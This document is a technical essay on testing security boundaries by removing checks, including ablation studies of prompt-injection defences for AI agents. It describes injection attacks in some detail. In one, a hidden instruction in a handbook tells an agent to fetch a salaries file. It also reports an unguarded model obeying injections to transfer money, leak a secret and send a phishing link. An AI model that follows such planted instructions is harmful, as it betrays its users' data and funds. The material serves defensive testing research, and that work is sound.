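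Testing all pairs is often affordable for a short list of important attacks. For larger cut sets, a tester can search one attack at a time:

1. Remove every check and confirm that the attack succeeds.
2. Restore the checks, repeat the attack, and read in the log which check refused it.
3. Remove that check and try again, continuing until the attack succeeds.
4. Put the removed checks back one at a time. If the attack still succeeds with a check back in place, leave it there. If the attack fails, take the check out again.

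The checks still missing at the end of the search form a minimal cut set. With 16 checks, the search takes at most 34 runs for each attack. On the document server, the log would list the path check first and then the file permissions, and these two form one minimal cut set. The search would miss the login because no log entry shows it refusing the request. Finding the set that contains the login requires testing pairs or knowing that the file permissions depend on the login.

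### PACE and attacks that already fail

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design to test three components of a defence that examines each tool call just before an agent makes it. Path confinement blocks calls when untrusted content could influence a harmful effect (a path here is a route of influence, not a file path). Effect verification compares what the call would do with what the user authorised. Boundary adaptation adjusts how the system carries out a decision, partly to avoid needless refusals. Li and colleagues ran all eight combinations of these components on the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives attack success rates for five of the benchmarks.

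| Layers switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | PASB | MSB | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 25.0% | 41.4% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Path confinement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Effect verification | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 23.3% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confinement and verification | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Confinement and adaptation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
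| Verification and adaptation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, path confinement and effect verification each stop every attack alone. Adding confinement to the undefended agent lowers attack success by 37.4 points, but adding it to an agent that already has verification does not lower it at all. Confinement's contribution depends on which other controls are running, so neither figure is its true contribution. Verification is both sufficient and necessary to stop the attacks on PASB, as is adaptation on MSB.

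Li and colleagues conclude that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own, because on each benchmark some smaller combination matches it. That is fair for each benchmark separately, but no single smaller combination matches it on all of them. Verification with adaptation comes closest, falling short only on WASP, where it let through three attacks in 24 cases and the full combination let through none. These numbers are too small to settle whether confinement is worth keeping.

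Confinement's zero attack rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because confinement alone kept the agent from completing most tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 66.7 percent to zero on AgentDyn and from 76.8 to 13.6 percent on AgentDojo. A layer that blocks nearly everything will pass any test of sufficiency that omits permitted actions. The experiment by He had the same problem, since every combination that included the check on cited evidence reached its low attack rate by refusing 69 to 80 percent of poisoned questions, and accuracy on unpoisoned questions fell by up to 74 points.

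The ASB column can't show that any layer works, because the attacks failed even with no defence, as they did in the Workspace test of Progent. The same happened on the Enhanced version of InjecAgent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these two sets of cases "identify no layer".

The ASB runs also seem to have had another problem. On the complete benchmark, attacks against the undefended Qwen agent succeeded between 13 and 89 percent of the time, depending on their type, and the agent completed about 30 percent of its tasks. On the 280 cases in the factorial experiment, the undefended agent completed no tasks. The agent completed 30 percent with confinement and verification, or with all three layers, and none with any other combination. Adding a defence shouldn't make an agent able to complete tasks, so the versions may have differed in some unintended way. An audit confirmed that Li and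 colleagues had selected the right cases, but it didn't explain why the agent completed no tasks in the other versions. Since the permitted actions also failed without the defence, these runs are inconclusive.

Testers should set aside attacks that fail on the undefended version, or report them separately, because counting them with the rest makes every combination look safer and hides the differences between layers. Li and colleagues excluded two columns of results from their main comparison because the undefended attack rate was zero.

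### What to record for each layer

For each layer, a tester should list the attacks it stops when it is the only layer on, and the attacks that the complete system stops but that succeed once this layer is removed. Both lists should include only attacks that succeed with every layer off, and permitted actions should work in every version the tester compares.

The document server's record might cover three forbidden actions. An outsider without an account requests the staff handbook, a staff member outside payroll requests the salaries, and a staff member requests unapproved drafts that the file permissions let all staff read. The path check includes its final slash.

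| Layer | Stops alone | Is the last barrier for |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Outsider reading the handbook | Outsider reading the handbook |
| Path check | Staff member reading the salaries or the drafts | Staff member reading the drafts |
| File permissions | None | None |

The salaries appear only in the middle column, so the path check can stop a request for them, but something else would stop it too. The drafts appear in both columns, so they have no second barrier, and the owner should consider tightening their permissions. The empty row for file permissions doesn't justify removing them, because they protect the salaries together with the login. Before deleting a layer with an empty row, the tester should test removing it together with each of the other layers, one pair at a time.

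The individual results behind the lists are also worth keeping. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) does this for an agent runtime with 43 tests and five mutants, each of which disables one mechanism. Each mutant causes between two and 15 tests to fail, and the published record includes the result of every test on every mutant, including passes. Someone who later adds a layer can rerun the same cases and compare the results with this record to see which attacks a second barrier now blocks.

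## Do tests that catch removed checks also catch real vulnerabilities?

Removing a check creates an artificial fault, while real vulnerabilities come from programmers who misread a requirement, compared the wrong values or forgot an entry point. A test that fails when a tester removes the path check will also fail if a colleague later deletes it by accident, but it may not catch these other mistakes. Researchers have studied this question mostly with ordinary bugs, and there is much less evidence about vulnerabilities.

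### Two assumptions about faults

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions from its early papers. The first is that programmers are competent, so a faulty program is close to a correct one. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests for simple faults also catch complex ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) give a more exact definition, in which a complex fault is coupled to a group of simple ones if any test that exposes the whole group also exposes the complex fault. If both assumptions hold, testers need to plant only small faults.

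The assumption about competence is harder to defend for security. The developer of the document server's preview feature may have been competent at making previews but not known that files needed a path check. Mutation tools change or delete existing code, and they don't usually add a rule that everyone forgot.

The coupling effect is doubtful for a different reason, which is that the attacker chooses the input. Let K(f) be the set of requests that expose a fault f. If somebody deletes the document server's path check, K contains every request for a readable file outside the public folder. If the check only lacks its final slash, K contains just the requests for sibling folders whose names begin with "public". So

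K(missing slash) ⊂ K(deleted check).

Any test that catches the missing slash also catches the deleted check, but the request for the salaries catches only the deleted check. Deleting a check is a small edit, but its large effect makes it one of the easier faults to catch. Many vulnerabilities are more like the missing slash. An attacker needs only one input that exposes them, and only a few odd inputs do.

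### What 357 real bugs showed

Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on bugs that developers had really made. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, among them a chart library, a compiler and a mathematics library. From 1,179 changes marked as bug fixes, they kept the 357 bugs that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. They then did the following for each bug:

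1. They took the fixed program and a version that differed from it only by containing the bug.
2. They arranged the developers' tests into two suites that differed by a single new or strengthened test. One suite missed the bug and the other caught it.
3. They made mutants of the classes that the fix had changed, using common mutation operators.
4. They counted the bug as coupled if the suite that caught it also killed at least one more mutant.

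The study used about 230,000 mutants in all.

| Result | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 (73%) |
| Not coupled, but a stronger version of an existing operator would help | 25 |
| Not coupled, but a new operator would help | 7 |
| Not coupled, and no obvious operator would help | 63 |

The 63 bugs in the last row are the 17 percent that Just and colleagues describe as an inherent limitation of mutation testing.

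A new test often runs extra code, and may kill extra mutants for that reason alone. Just and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 258 pairs of suites with equal coverage. The suite that caught the bug killed more mutants in 59 percent of these pairs, compared with 94 percent where coverage had increased. With equal coverage, the test that caught the bug killed only two additional mutants on average. These mutants came disproportionately from changed conditions, changed comparisons and deleted statements, which is encouraging for testing a boundary by removing its checks.

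But an off-the-shelf tool may not delete those refusals. Twelve of the 25 bugs in the table's second row involved control-flow statements such as `return` and `break`. Mutation tools for Java usually don't delete these because removing them can stop the program from compiling. The document server refuses a request with `return 404`, so a standard tool could easily skip the most important mutant and still report a high score.

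The experiment behind the 73 percent started with a test that caught the bug and checked whether it killed another mutant. This is the reverse of coupling, which by definition means that killing the mutants is enough to catch the bug. A different test might kill the same mutant and still miss the bug, as the salaries request misses the final slash.

Just and colleagues also made their mutants from the fixed programs. When the bug was a missing check, the fixed program contained that check, so a mutant could delete it. A tester who has only the faulty program can't delete a check that isn't there. So for bugs caused by missing code, the figure probably overstates what mutation would have revealed before anyone knew about the bug. The study covered only bugs that developers had noticed and fixed, and the researchers didn't select them for their effect on security.

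Andrews (2005) found that tool-generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A low score on handwritten security mutants, such as those Xiao and colleagues made for chip designs, could therefore understate how well the tests catch real vulnerabilities.

### Does a higher mutation score mean more bugs found?

Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more of the real bugs, even after they controlled for coverage. But they didn't control for the number of tests. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs, so mutation scores and bug detection could rise together even if killing mutants had little to do with finding bugs.

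Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, examined this with 231 bugs from the same five Java programs and 68 from four C programs. They drew samples of 10,000 test suites and compared each suite's mutation score with whether it caught the bug. When the suites varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the suites were the same size, most correlations were between about 0.05 and 0.20.

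Holding test suite size constant may remove some of the real benefit along with the distortion, since the usual way to kill a surviving mutant is to add a test. Even at equal size, suites in the top tenth by mutation score detected some bugs more often than randomly chosen suites did. For bugs with a statistically significant difference, detection improved by an average of 11 percent in Java and 46 percent in C. There was no significant improvement for 93 of the Java bugs and nine of the C bugs.

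Papadakis and colleagues found a likely explanation for the weak correlations. For most bugs, the same tests tended to detect both the bug and at least one mutant. But these closely matching mutants made up less than 1 percent of the total, so the overall score mostly reflected mutants unrelated to the bug. This is another reason to judge survivors individually instead of relying on the overall score.

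Large companies also have a practical reason to be selective. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, note that computing a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible. Hill cites Petrović and Ivanković's account of mutation testing at Google, where engineers explicitly exclude "arid" lines (those not worth mutating) instead of counting them as caught. A team that copies this practice at a security boundary should be careful about excluding its logging code. Liu's audit log, for example, blocked nothing but held the evidence of what had been refused.

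Kiele and colleagues looked for more informative mutants by showing a language model the existing tests. They gave the model a short programming problem, a correct solution and a few tests, and prompted it to introduce a bug that all those tests would miss. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check whether the change was really a bug. The table shows how often each method produced a mutant that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, for two collections of Python exercises.

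| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language model that doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The comparison favours the model that saw the tests because it could aim at their gaps, but that is what a tester wants a model to do. Given the document server's path check and the salaries request, such a model might well suggest dropping the final slash. The exercises had only about three to eight visible tests each and no security boundary, and the bugs were still artificial. The experiment shows that a model can find gaps in small test suites, but not that real vulnerabilities lie in those gaps.

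### Mutants that imitate vulnerabilities

Some researchers design mutants to look like security mistakes. Hill recounts that Loise and colleagues defined fifteen mutation operators for this purpose in Java and reported that standard operators are unlikely to introduce comparable vulnerabilities. A good score from a general-purpose tool is therefore weak evidence that a program's security tests are good. Even a realistic mutant may be much easier to catch than the vulnerability it imitates.

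One way to judge whether mutants are realistic is to run the same tests on them and on real vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes mutants made from Vul4J, a collection of real vulnerabilities in Java programs. Each vulnerability comes with a fix and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. A language model generated thousands of small changes to the fixed code. About 4 percent of these mutants failed the same tests with the same error messages as the original vulnerability, and together they reproduced the failures of 15 vulnerabilities, roughly 55 percent of the collection.

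One of the 15 is CVE-2018-1000850, a path traversal much like the one on the document server. The vulnerable program inserted a caller's text into a web address without checking whether the result contained `.` or `..` as a step in the path. The fix added a check on the completed address. The mutant changes one argument, so the check runs on the parameter's name instead of the address. This lets the dangerous text through and restores the vulnerability.

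This supports the assumption that real vulnerabilities can be small edits away from correct code, at least for the 15 that the model reproduced. But the model worked from code that somebody had already repaired. Before the repair, the code didn't check the completed address, so there was no such check to mutate by switching it to the wrong variable. Such mutants are good for testing whether a suite would detect the return of a known vulnerability, but they are much less informative about one that nobody has found.

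Two faults that fail the same test can still differ in other ways. When Garg and Degiovanni asked 14 language models to repair real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones, the models did better on the real ones, possibly because their training data included the published repairs.

### Mutants that found flaws in security tools

The clearest cases of mutation exposing unknown security flaws come from tests of security tools. Ami and colleagues' MASC, which Hill describes in detail, tests detectors, which are programs that search code for misuse of cryptography, such as encrypting data with DES, an old and weak method. MASC changes the code that the detector reads, rather than the detector itself. It writes each known misuse in many different ways and checks whether the detector still recognises it.

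Ami and colleagues used MASC's twelve mutation operators to place 20,303 mutants in thirteen Android apps and four parts of a server program, then ran nine detectors on them. They found 19 previously undocumented flaws in the detectors, which came to 76 instances because several detectors shared the same flaws. In 31 of these instances, the detector missed even a plain example of the misuse. The other 45 appeared only with the mutated versions. One detector, CryptoGuard, warned about "DES" but not about "des".

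These were real flaws that the tools' developers hadn't documented, so small artificial changes can lead to real discoveries. But the mutants were variations on known misuses, and a missed warning is less direct evidence than a working attack.

Ami and colleagues also found a serious problem that their mutants hadn't revealed. CryptoGuard couldn't handle apps whose code was split across several files, so it analysed only 871 of the 2,515 Android mutants until the researchers patched it. It also skipped any class whose package name contained "android.", which excluded some popular apps. In either case, a developer could have received a clean report on code that the tool hadn't analysed.

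### Four forgeries in Hill's verifier

Hill's study covers both removed checks and working attacks, but its results describe only one system, which he evaluated himself. He is responsible for the verifier, its tests, the mutation tool and the paper, and every entry in the verifier's public registry comes from his own projects.

Each bundle contains software test result files, a hash of each file and some headline numbers, which the verifier should recompute from the files. An outside auditor, Giulio D'Erme, showed that the verifier could accept false numbers. His bundle claimed 9,999 verdicts, though the original result file held three. He replaced that file's contents with `null` and recorded the correct hash for the new file. The verifier accepted the bundle because it had no numbers to recompute and so found no mismatch.

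Hill merged the auditor's repair and then found four more forgeries by hand.

| Forgery | Why the verifier accepted it |
|---|---|
| Write the headline numbers as text | It compared only values stored as numbers |
| Delete the instruction to recompute a number | No rule required an instruction for every file |
| Capitalise the severity labels of failed cases | It gave unknown labels a weight of zero |
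| Delete the values that identify a test run | It compared these values only if they were present |

A forger could remove failed cases from the score by capitalizing one letter in each case's label. The verifier computed a vulnerability score by dividing the weight of the failed cases by the weight of all graded cases. In Hill's example, cases weighing 8 and 2 had failed, out of a total weight of 22, so the correct score was 10/22, or about 0.45. When he changed "critical" to "Critical" and "med" to "Med" on only the failed cases, their weight dropped to zero. The score became 0/12, and the registry would have published a perfect result despite the recorded failures.

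In two of the four cases, the specification allowed the forgery. It let non-numeric values through and explicitly gave unknown severity labels a weight of zero, so a proof that the verifier met its specification would have succeeded despite the forgery.

### Removing 112 refusals

Hill then ran the experiment from the opening section, disabling the verifier's 112 refusals one at a time. He counted a removal as caught if a unit test failed, if the verifier stopped accepting a good bundle, or if it stopped refusing one of sixteen tampered bundles. The unit tests caught 37 of the removals, and the other 75 went unnoticed.

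Hill had kept the sixteen tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse. When he ran them without the unit tests, they caught only 10 of the 112 removals, and they could never have caught more than 16. Removing a refusal lets a tampered bundle through only if no other refusal would reject it, so each bundle can catch at most one removal.

The table shows how the score changed as Hill worked on the verifier.

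| Stage | Removals caught | Score | Tests in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 37 of 112 | 33.0% | 114 |
| After repairing the four forgeries | 39 of 119 | 32.8% | 114 |
| After adding a test for each of the 75 survivors | 112 of 119 | 94.1% | 189 |
| After further additions to the verifier and its tests | 143 of 143 | 100% | 258 |

Hill repaired the verifier by writing seven new refusals, and added a tampered bundle to the tests for each of the four forgeries. The verifier now rejected all four, but the tests caught the removal of only two of the seven new refusals. Of the original 112 refusals, they caught the removal of 37, the same number as before the repairs.

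Hill compares this with a report by Bilal and Mughal on a rental-search assistant. The assistant's test suite grew to 1,553 cases in six weeks and kept passing while users kept running into defects. One quoting error, visible only in a real browser, reached users twice. The developers had added a test after the first repair, but it ran in the same browserless environment that had missed the error. Bilal and Mughal made no mutants, so their report provides no evidence about removed checks. It does show the same limitation in another system, that a test written for one bug may not catch the next, or even the same bug if it returns.

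### How well the removals predicted the forgeries

Three of the four forgeries got around refusals that were among the 75 survivors, which Hill calls the strongest validation of his method. The fourth, the deleted instruction, involved a file that nothing checked, so the verifier had no refusal to remove.

The three matches are weaker evidence than they look. Two thirds of all refusals survived, so three picked at random would all have survived about 30 percent of the time.

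Killing those three mutants also might not have stopped the forgeries. The verifier already rejected bundles with wrong identifying values, but it accepted bundles that lacked those values. A test that supplied a wrong value would have caught the removal of that check, but the forgery would still have worked. Hill learned from the surviving mutants which parts of the verifier to examine more closely, but he still had to think of the attacks.

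A perfect score didn't rule out further flaws. The version that scored 143 out of 143 accepted the auditor's later bundle, in which a symbolic link pointed to a file outside the bundle. It also accepted some false accuracy figures in Hill's own example of a valid bundle, where one series listed accuracies of 0.66 and 0.9 although its recorded failures implied materially lower values. The verifier never compared the listed accuracies with the recorded failures, so there was again no refusal for a mutant to remove.

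### How the mutation score misled

Hill's first measurement after the repairs counted 119 out of 119 removals as caught, but the correct result was 39. The unmodified verifier was already failing two tests, so the suite failed on every mutant and the tool counted every removal as caught. Checking first that the suite passed on the unmodified system would have prevented this error, and Hill's tool now requires that check.

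The score's denominator can change too. Hill showed this by moving four refusals for mismatched values into one shared helper function. The verifier behaved as before, but the tool found three fewer refusals to remove. A test for any one of the four cases would catch the removal of the shared refusal, so the tests for the other three could be deleted without lowering the score. He later made the tool stop if the number of refusals differed from the expected number.

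New code can lower the score. Over the project's history it fell four times, once from 131 out of 131 to 139 out of 143, because Hill had added refusals without enough tests. The number of removals caught never fell, but a team that watches only the percentage could mistake these drops for a loss of existing protection. The count also omits six places where the verifier rejects a bundle in other ways, such as returning early or raising an error.

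Most of the increase from 39 to 112 shows only that six workers got through the list of surviving mutants. They shared one copy of the code and wrote the 75 new tests from that list. Each test requires one exact list of reasons for rejection, so it has to fail when the refusal it checks for disappears. The comparison with the four repairs is also uneven, because the 75 tests took much more work and were written specifically to raise the score. Hill acknowledges both points.

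The work was still useful. To write the tests, the workers had to find a bundle that triggered each refusal, which showed that very few refusals were unreachable. For most of the tests, removing the refusal let the tampered bundle pass completely, which meant the refusal was the only protection against that bundle. An automatic minimum score later caught a comparison that Hill had added and forgotten to test.

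In all, Hill counts seven occasions on which his tools reported success without measuring anything. Besides the two start-up failures with the tampered bundles and the false perfect score, there were four others:

- A script tried to alter a bundle but used the wrong file name. The verifier accepted the unaltered bundle, which looked like a successful forgery.
- Hill tested an apparent fifth forgery on an outdated copy of the code. It stopped working when he updated the copy.
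- A command to update the numbers in the paper's abstract found no matching text and changed nothing. The paper still built without an error.
- A setting for the build server contained the same folder name twice. The server couldn't find the files that some tests needed, so it silently skipped those tests.

A later problem on Windows shows why a matching exit code isn't enough. A default installation of Git, which developers use to copy the project, changed the line endings in the files, so their hashes no longer matched. The verifier still rejected all twenty tampered bundles, but for fourteen of them it no longer gave the reason the bundle was meant to demonstrate. Anyone who checked only that the tampered bundles failed would have missed the problem, although the good bundle now failed too.

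A fairer score would use mutants that nobody had in mind while writing the tests. Hill proposes to announce a second set of operators, including reversed comparisons and shifted limits, before running them, but hasn't yet done so. Other teams can do the same on a small scale by writing tests against deleted refusals and then scoring them on narrower faults, such as a missing slash.

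## Does the method work when an AI agent makes the attempt?

Hill's tampered bundles went straight to the verifier, but someone who wants to misuse an AI agent usually has to go through its language model, which may never make the forbidden request. Suppose staff use an agent to summarise files from the document server, and an attacker hides an instruction in the handbook to fetch `../private/salaries.txt` and add it to the summary. A tester asks for a summary of the handbook and gets one that contains no salaries. The run tests the path check only if the agent requested the salaries file. It may instead have stopped reading before it reached the instruction, or read it and carried on with its task.

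### Exposure, attempt, block and effect

A tester can separate these cases by counting four events in each session:

- Exposure: the malicious text reaches the model.
- Attempt: the agent then makes a call that would achieve the attacker's goal if nothing stopped it.
- Block: a check stops that call.
- Effect: the attacker's goal comes true.

Let N be the number of sessions, E those with an exposure, A those that also have an attempt, and F those that end in the effect. The attack success rate is then

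F/N = E/N × A/E × F/A.

The boundary influences only the last factor. A success rate of zero may mean that the boundary blocked thirty attempts or that the agent never made one. The interception rate, the share of attempts that a check blocks, distinguishes these cases, but it is undefined if the agent made no attempts.

Recognising an attempt takes care because a blocked call has no effect to inspect. Liu applied each suspicious call to an isolated copy of the environment and checked whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Judging by the text alone is riskier. The judging instructions in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, warn against counting a success merely because the injected instruction appears in an email or a tool's output. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) requires evidence that the agent encountered the injection and that the injection led to the effect. A difference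 from an attack-free run isn't enough, since an agent's runs vary even without an attack.

Published success rates often provide little evidence about these stages. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of an agent program under prompt injection. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6 percent of them, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4 percent. In another 21.6 percent, the malicious text reached the model but the agent didn't carry out any part of the attack. Most of the runs are therefore evidence about the model and provide little evidence about any check behind it. The measured rate of partial compliance also depended on the judging method, with 2.0 percent under one method and 7.3 percent under another for the same runs.

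### Two models and two guards

Liu counted all four events as two live models, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro, worked on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates email, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each model worked without a guard, behind Liu's own runtime, and behind a separately written gateway that enforces the same rules. Both guards allowed all reads but only the writes that appear in the benchmark's reference solution to the task.

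Liu tried four kinds of injection on eight other tasks, kept the two that did best, and froze them before the test. One replaced a document the agent had to read. The other presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished step of the user's task. The table counts sessions with either injection.

| Model | Guard | Sessions | With an attempt | With a blocked attempt | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
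| GPT | None | 48 | 0 | No guard | 0 |
| GPT | Gateway | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT | Runtime | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | None | 30 | 4 | No guard | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Gateway | 33 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Runtime | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The injected text reached GPT in 141 of its 144 sessions, but GPT never attempted the attack, so its interception rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). A vendor could truthfully advertise that no attack succeeded in the 96 guarded sessions, but none succeeded in the 48 unguarded ones either. The result therefore has the same flaw as the benchmarks where attacks fail without any defence. Filters that reject suspicious input have a similar problem. *BASIS* (2026) measures how often such a filter rejects injections that the model would have resisted anyway, and leaves the rate undefined when there are no such injections.

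DeepSeek did attempt the attacks, which put the guards to the test. Without a guard, it transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With a guard, it tried to reach the same kinds of goal and failed. The gateway blocked all 7 attempted calls across four sessions, and the runtime blocked all 3 in a single session.

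This is good evidence that both guards work against these calls, though there were only ten. The model made an attempt in fewer sessions behind the runtime than behind the gateway, perhaps by chance, so this difference doesn't show that the runtime is the better guard. All the attempts came from the injection that posed as an unfinished step. The replaced documents had caused most of the successful attacks on the eight practice tasks but led to no attempts here, so the runs don't show how the guards handle them.

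Liu then repeated the experiment on 24 new tasks with three other models and an attacker that rewrote its text after a failure. The text reached the model in 211 of 212 scored first-round sessions, and again no model attempted the attack, with or without a guard. Liu gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the attack's success rate, from 0 successes in 209 completed trials. Since the unguarded agents also made no attempts, that bound describes the models' behaviour under this attacker and would have been the same if both guards had been broken.

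### The cost to legitimate tasks

The guards interfered with ordinary work. On the 24 original tasks without an injection, GPT completed 19 without a guard, 16 behind the gateway and 17 behind the runtime. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance, and Liu's 95 percent intervals reach zero. The later experiment gives stronger evidence of interference. Without a guard, 68 of 69 attack-free sessions succeeded, compared with 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 behind the runtime.

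In the original experiment, the guards refused 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack. Fifteen differed from the reference solution in a date or time, ten in the name of a chat channel, eight in a title, and five in a city and its postal code. The other two used a tool that the reference solution didn't. In 13 sessions, the guarded agent failed a task that the same model completed in the matching unguarded session, although some of these failures would probably have happened anyway.

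Liu classified all 241 writes that the guards refused across both experiments to check whether formatting differences had caused the refusals. In 219 cases the write differed from the reference in substance, and in only one was it equivalent. Accepting other date formats, city names or capital letters would have changed none of the 241 decisions. But a reference solution is only one way to do a task. An agent that calls a meeting "Budget review" instead of "Budget meeting" has made a different calendar entry, and most users wouldn't mind. Liu acknowledges that refusing a write that differs from the reference may or may not be a mistake. The study gives a fair idea of how much strict permissions interfere with an agent's work, but a company would write its permissions without knowing the right answer to each task, so its own results could be quite different.

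### A caller that always tries

The simplest way to get attempts is to replace the model with a scripted caller, a short program that uses the agent's account and permissions to send the forbidden call. Every run then reaches the boundary, so one run of each version is usually enough, as it was for the document server. Liu's sixteen removals used such a caller, as did the tests of five disabled mechanisms in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*. In all five cases, the tests failed on an assertion instead of a crash, which makes the kills more convincing, although according to the paper, five mutants are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

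To test the path check, the script would call the agent's file tool with `../private/salaries.txt`, and the four-run method would then apply unchanged.

A scripted caller leaves out several things:

- how often a model would make the call;
- calls that a model might invent and the author of the script didn't think of;
- what the agent does after a refusal, such as trying another route or abandoning the user's task;
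- any protection that the model itself provides.

A script can still be informative about the routes its author thinks of. Liu sent scripted calls to real tool servers in an isolated network, using twelve workflows. Both guards stopped a write to a file that the agent had no permission to change. As in Liu's earlier test, both let a secret through when it was sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. A stricter rule, which limits what an agent may send after reading something sensitive, stopped those leaks but also refused an unrelated note. In the workflow where the secret had no label marking it as sensitive, every configuration Liu tried leaked it.

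As a compromise, a tester can save the calls that a live model made and replay them on versions with and without the check, so the model's choices can't differ between the two. Liu did this with 655 sessions recorded with the guards in place, using a rule that approved every write the guards had refused, which amounts to removing the guards' refusals. Liu replayed each session up to the first decision that changed. In four sessions the newly approved write achieved the attacker's goal, so the refusals were needed to stop those four attacks. Liu stopped at the changed decision because a live model would have received a different reply from that point on, and nobody knows what it would have done next.

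### How many runs are enough

With a live model, the same task can end differently each time, so one run of each version no longer settles anything. Suppose an attack never succeeds in 20 runs against the intact system. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5 percent satisfies

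(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If an agent's attack fails in all 20 runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 14 percent. An attack that succeeds one time in seven would be a disaster on most systems, and 20 failed attempts barely rule it out. Fifty failed attempts without a success lower the bound to 5.8 percent, and 299 lower it to 1 percent.

The comparison with the mutant is a separate calculation. Suppose the attack succeeds in 0 of 20 runs with the check in place and in 8 of 20 with the check removed. Fisher's exact test takes the eight successes as given and asks how likely they would be to land entirely in the mutant's runs if the check made no difference:

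C(20, 8) / C(40, 8) = 125,970 / 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is a one-sided p-value, because the tester expected the removal to help the attack. The next table shows how the p-value depends on the mutant's results when the intact system has no successes in 20 runs.

| Successes on the mutant | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.50 |
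| 4 of 20 | 0.053 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.024 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.0016 |

One success on the mutant shows that the attack is possible, but not that the check stops it, because a single success would be equally likely to turn up in either group if the check did nothing. If the attack works only 5 percent of the time on the mutant, 20 runs will contain no success more than a third of the time. A tester should therefore begin with an injection that the model often obeys. If there isn't one, a scripted caller can test the check with far less effort.

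Tasks also differ in difficulty, so it helps to pair the runs. The tester gives both versions the same task, injection, starting data and model, then compares the results within each task. The tester also alternates between the versions so that if the provider updates the model during testing, the change affects both. Running one task twenty times shows only how the agent behaves on that task, so the tester needs to run many different tasks.

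In Liu's experiment, the gateway changed the attack results on only three of the 24 tasks, which is too few to give a significant result however good the gateway was. If it had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way with probability 2/2³ = 0.25, which is the p-value Liu reports. At least six tasks would have had to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

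Some testing tools include this uncertainty in their verdicts. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that an agent's test can pass, fail or be inconclusive. The tester chooses the lowest acceptable pass rate, say 85 percent, and calculates a confidence interval for the agent's pass rate from its runs. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above 85 percent, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of its runs, the test is still inconclusive after 100 runs and passes only after about 200.

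Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which updates the evidence after every run and stops when the evidence crosses a preset limit. For telling a 90 percent pass rate from an 80 percent one, his formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether or not the agent has got worse, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs would need. His worked example gives 34 runs for the worse agent, which doesn't follow from the formula. The limits have to be set first because a tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every run and stops at the first significant one will find differences that don't exist.

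### Changing the agent itself

Testers can mutate the agent as well as the guard, to check whether the tests detect a change to the agent's instructions or a replacement of its model. AgentAssay has twelve operators for this, each of which changes one component.

| Part of the agent | Changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, or drop an instruction |
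| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, or make a description misleading |
| Model | Use another model of similar ability, or an older or weaker version |
| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant passages, or reorder it |

Because an agent's behaviour varies even without a mutation, Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed only if the verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a significant and sufficiently large amount, or the distribution of outputs or actions shifts significantly. The last criterion is too loose for a security test, because a mutant that takes longer routes to the same answer would count as killed even though it does nothing forbidden.

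The twelve operators are also of limited use for testing a security boundary. Only dropping an instruction resembles removing a check, while removing a tool takes away an ability. Bhardwaj defines an agent to include the code that controls its steps, and a developer might well put an approval check there, but none of the operators changes that code.

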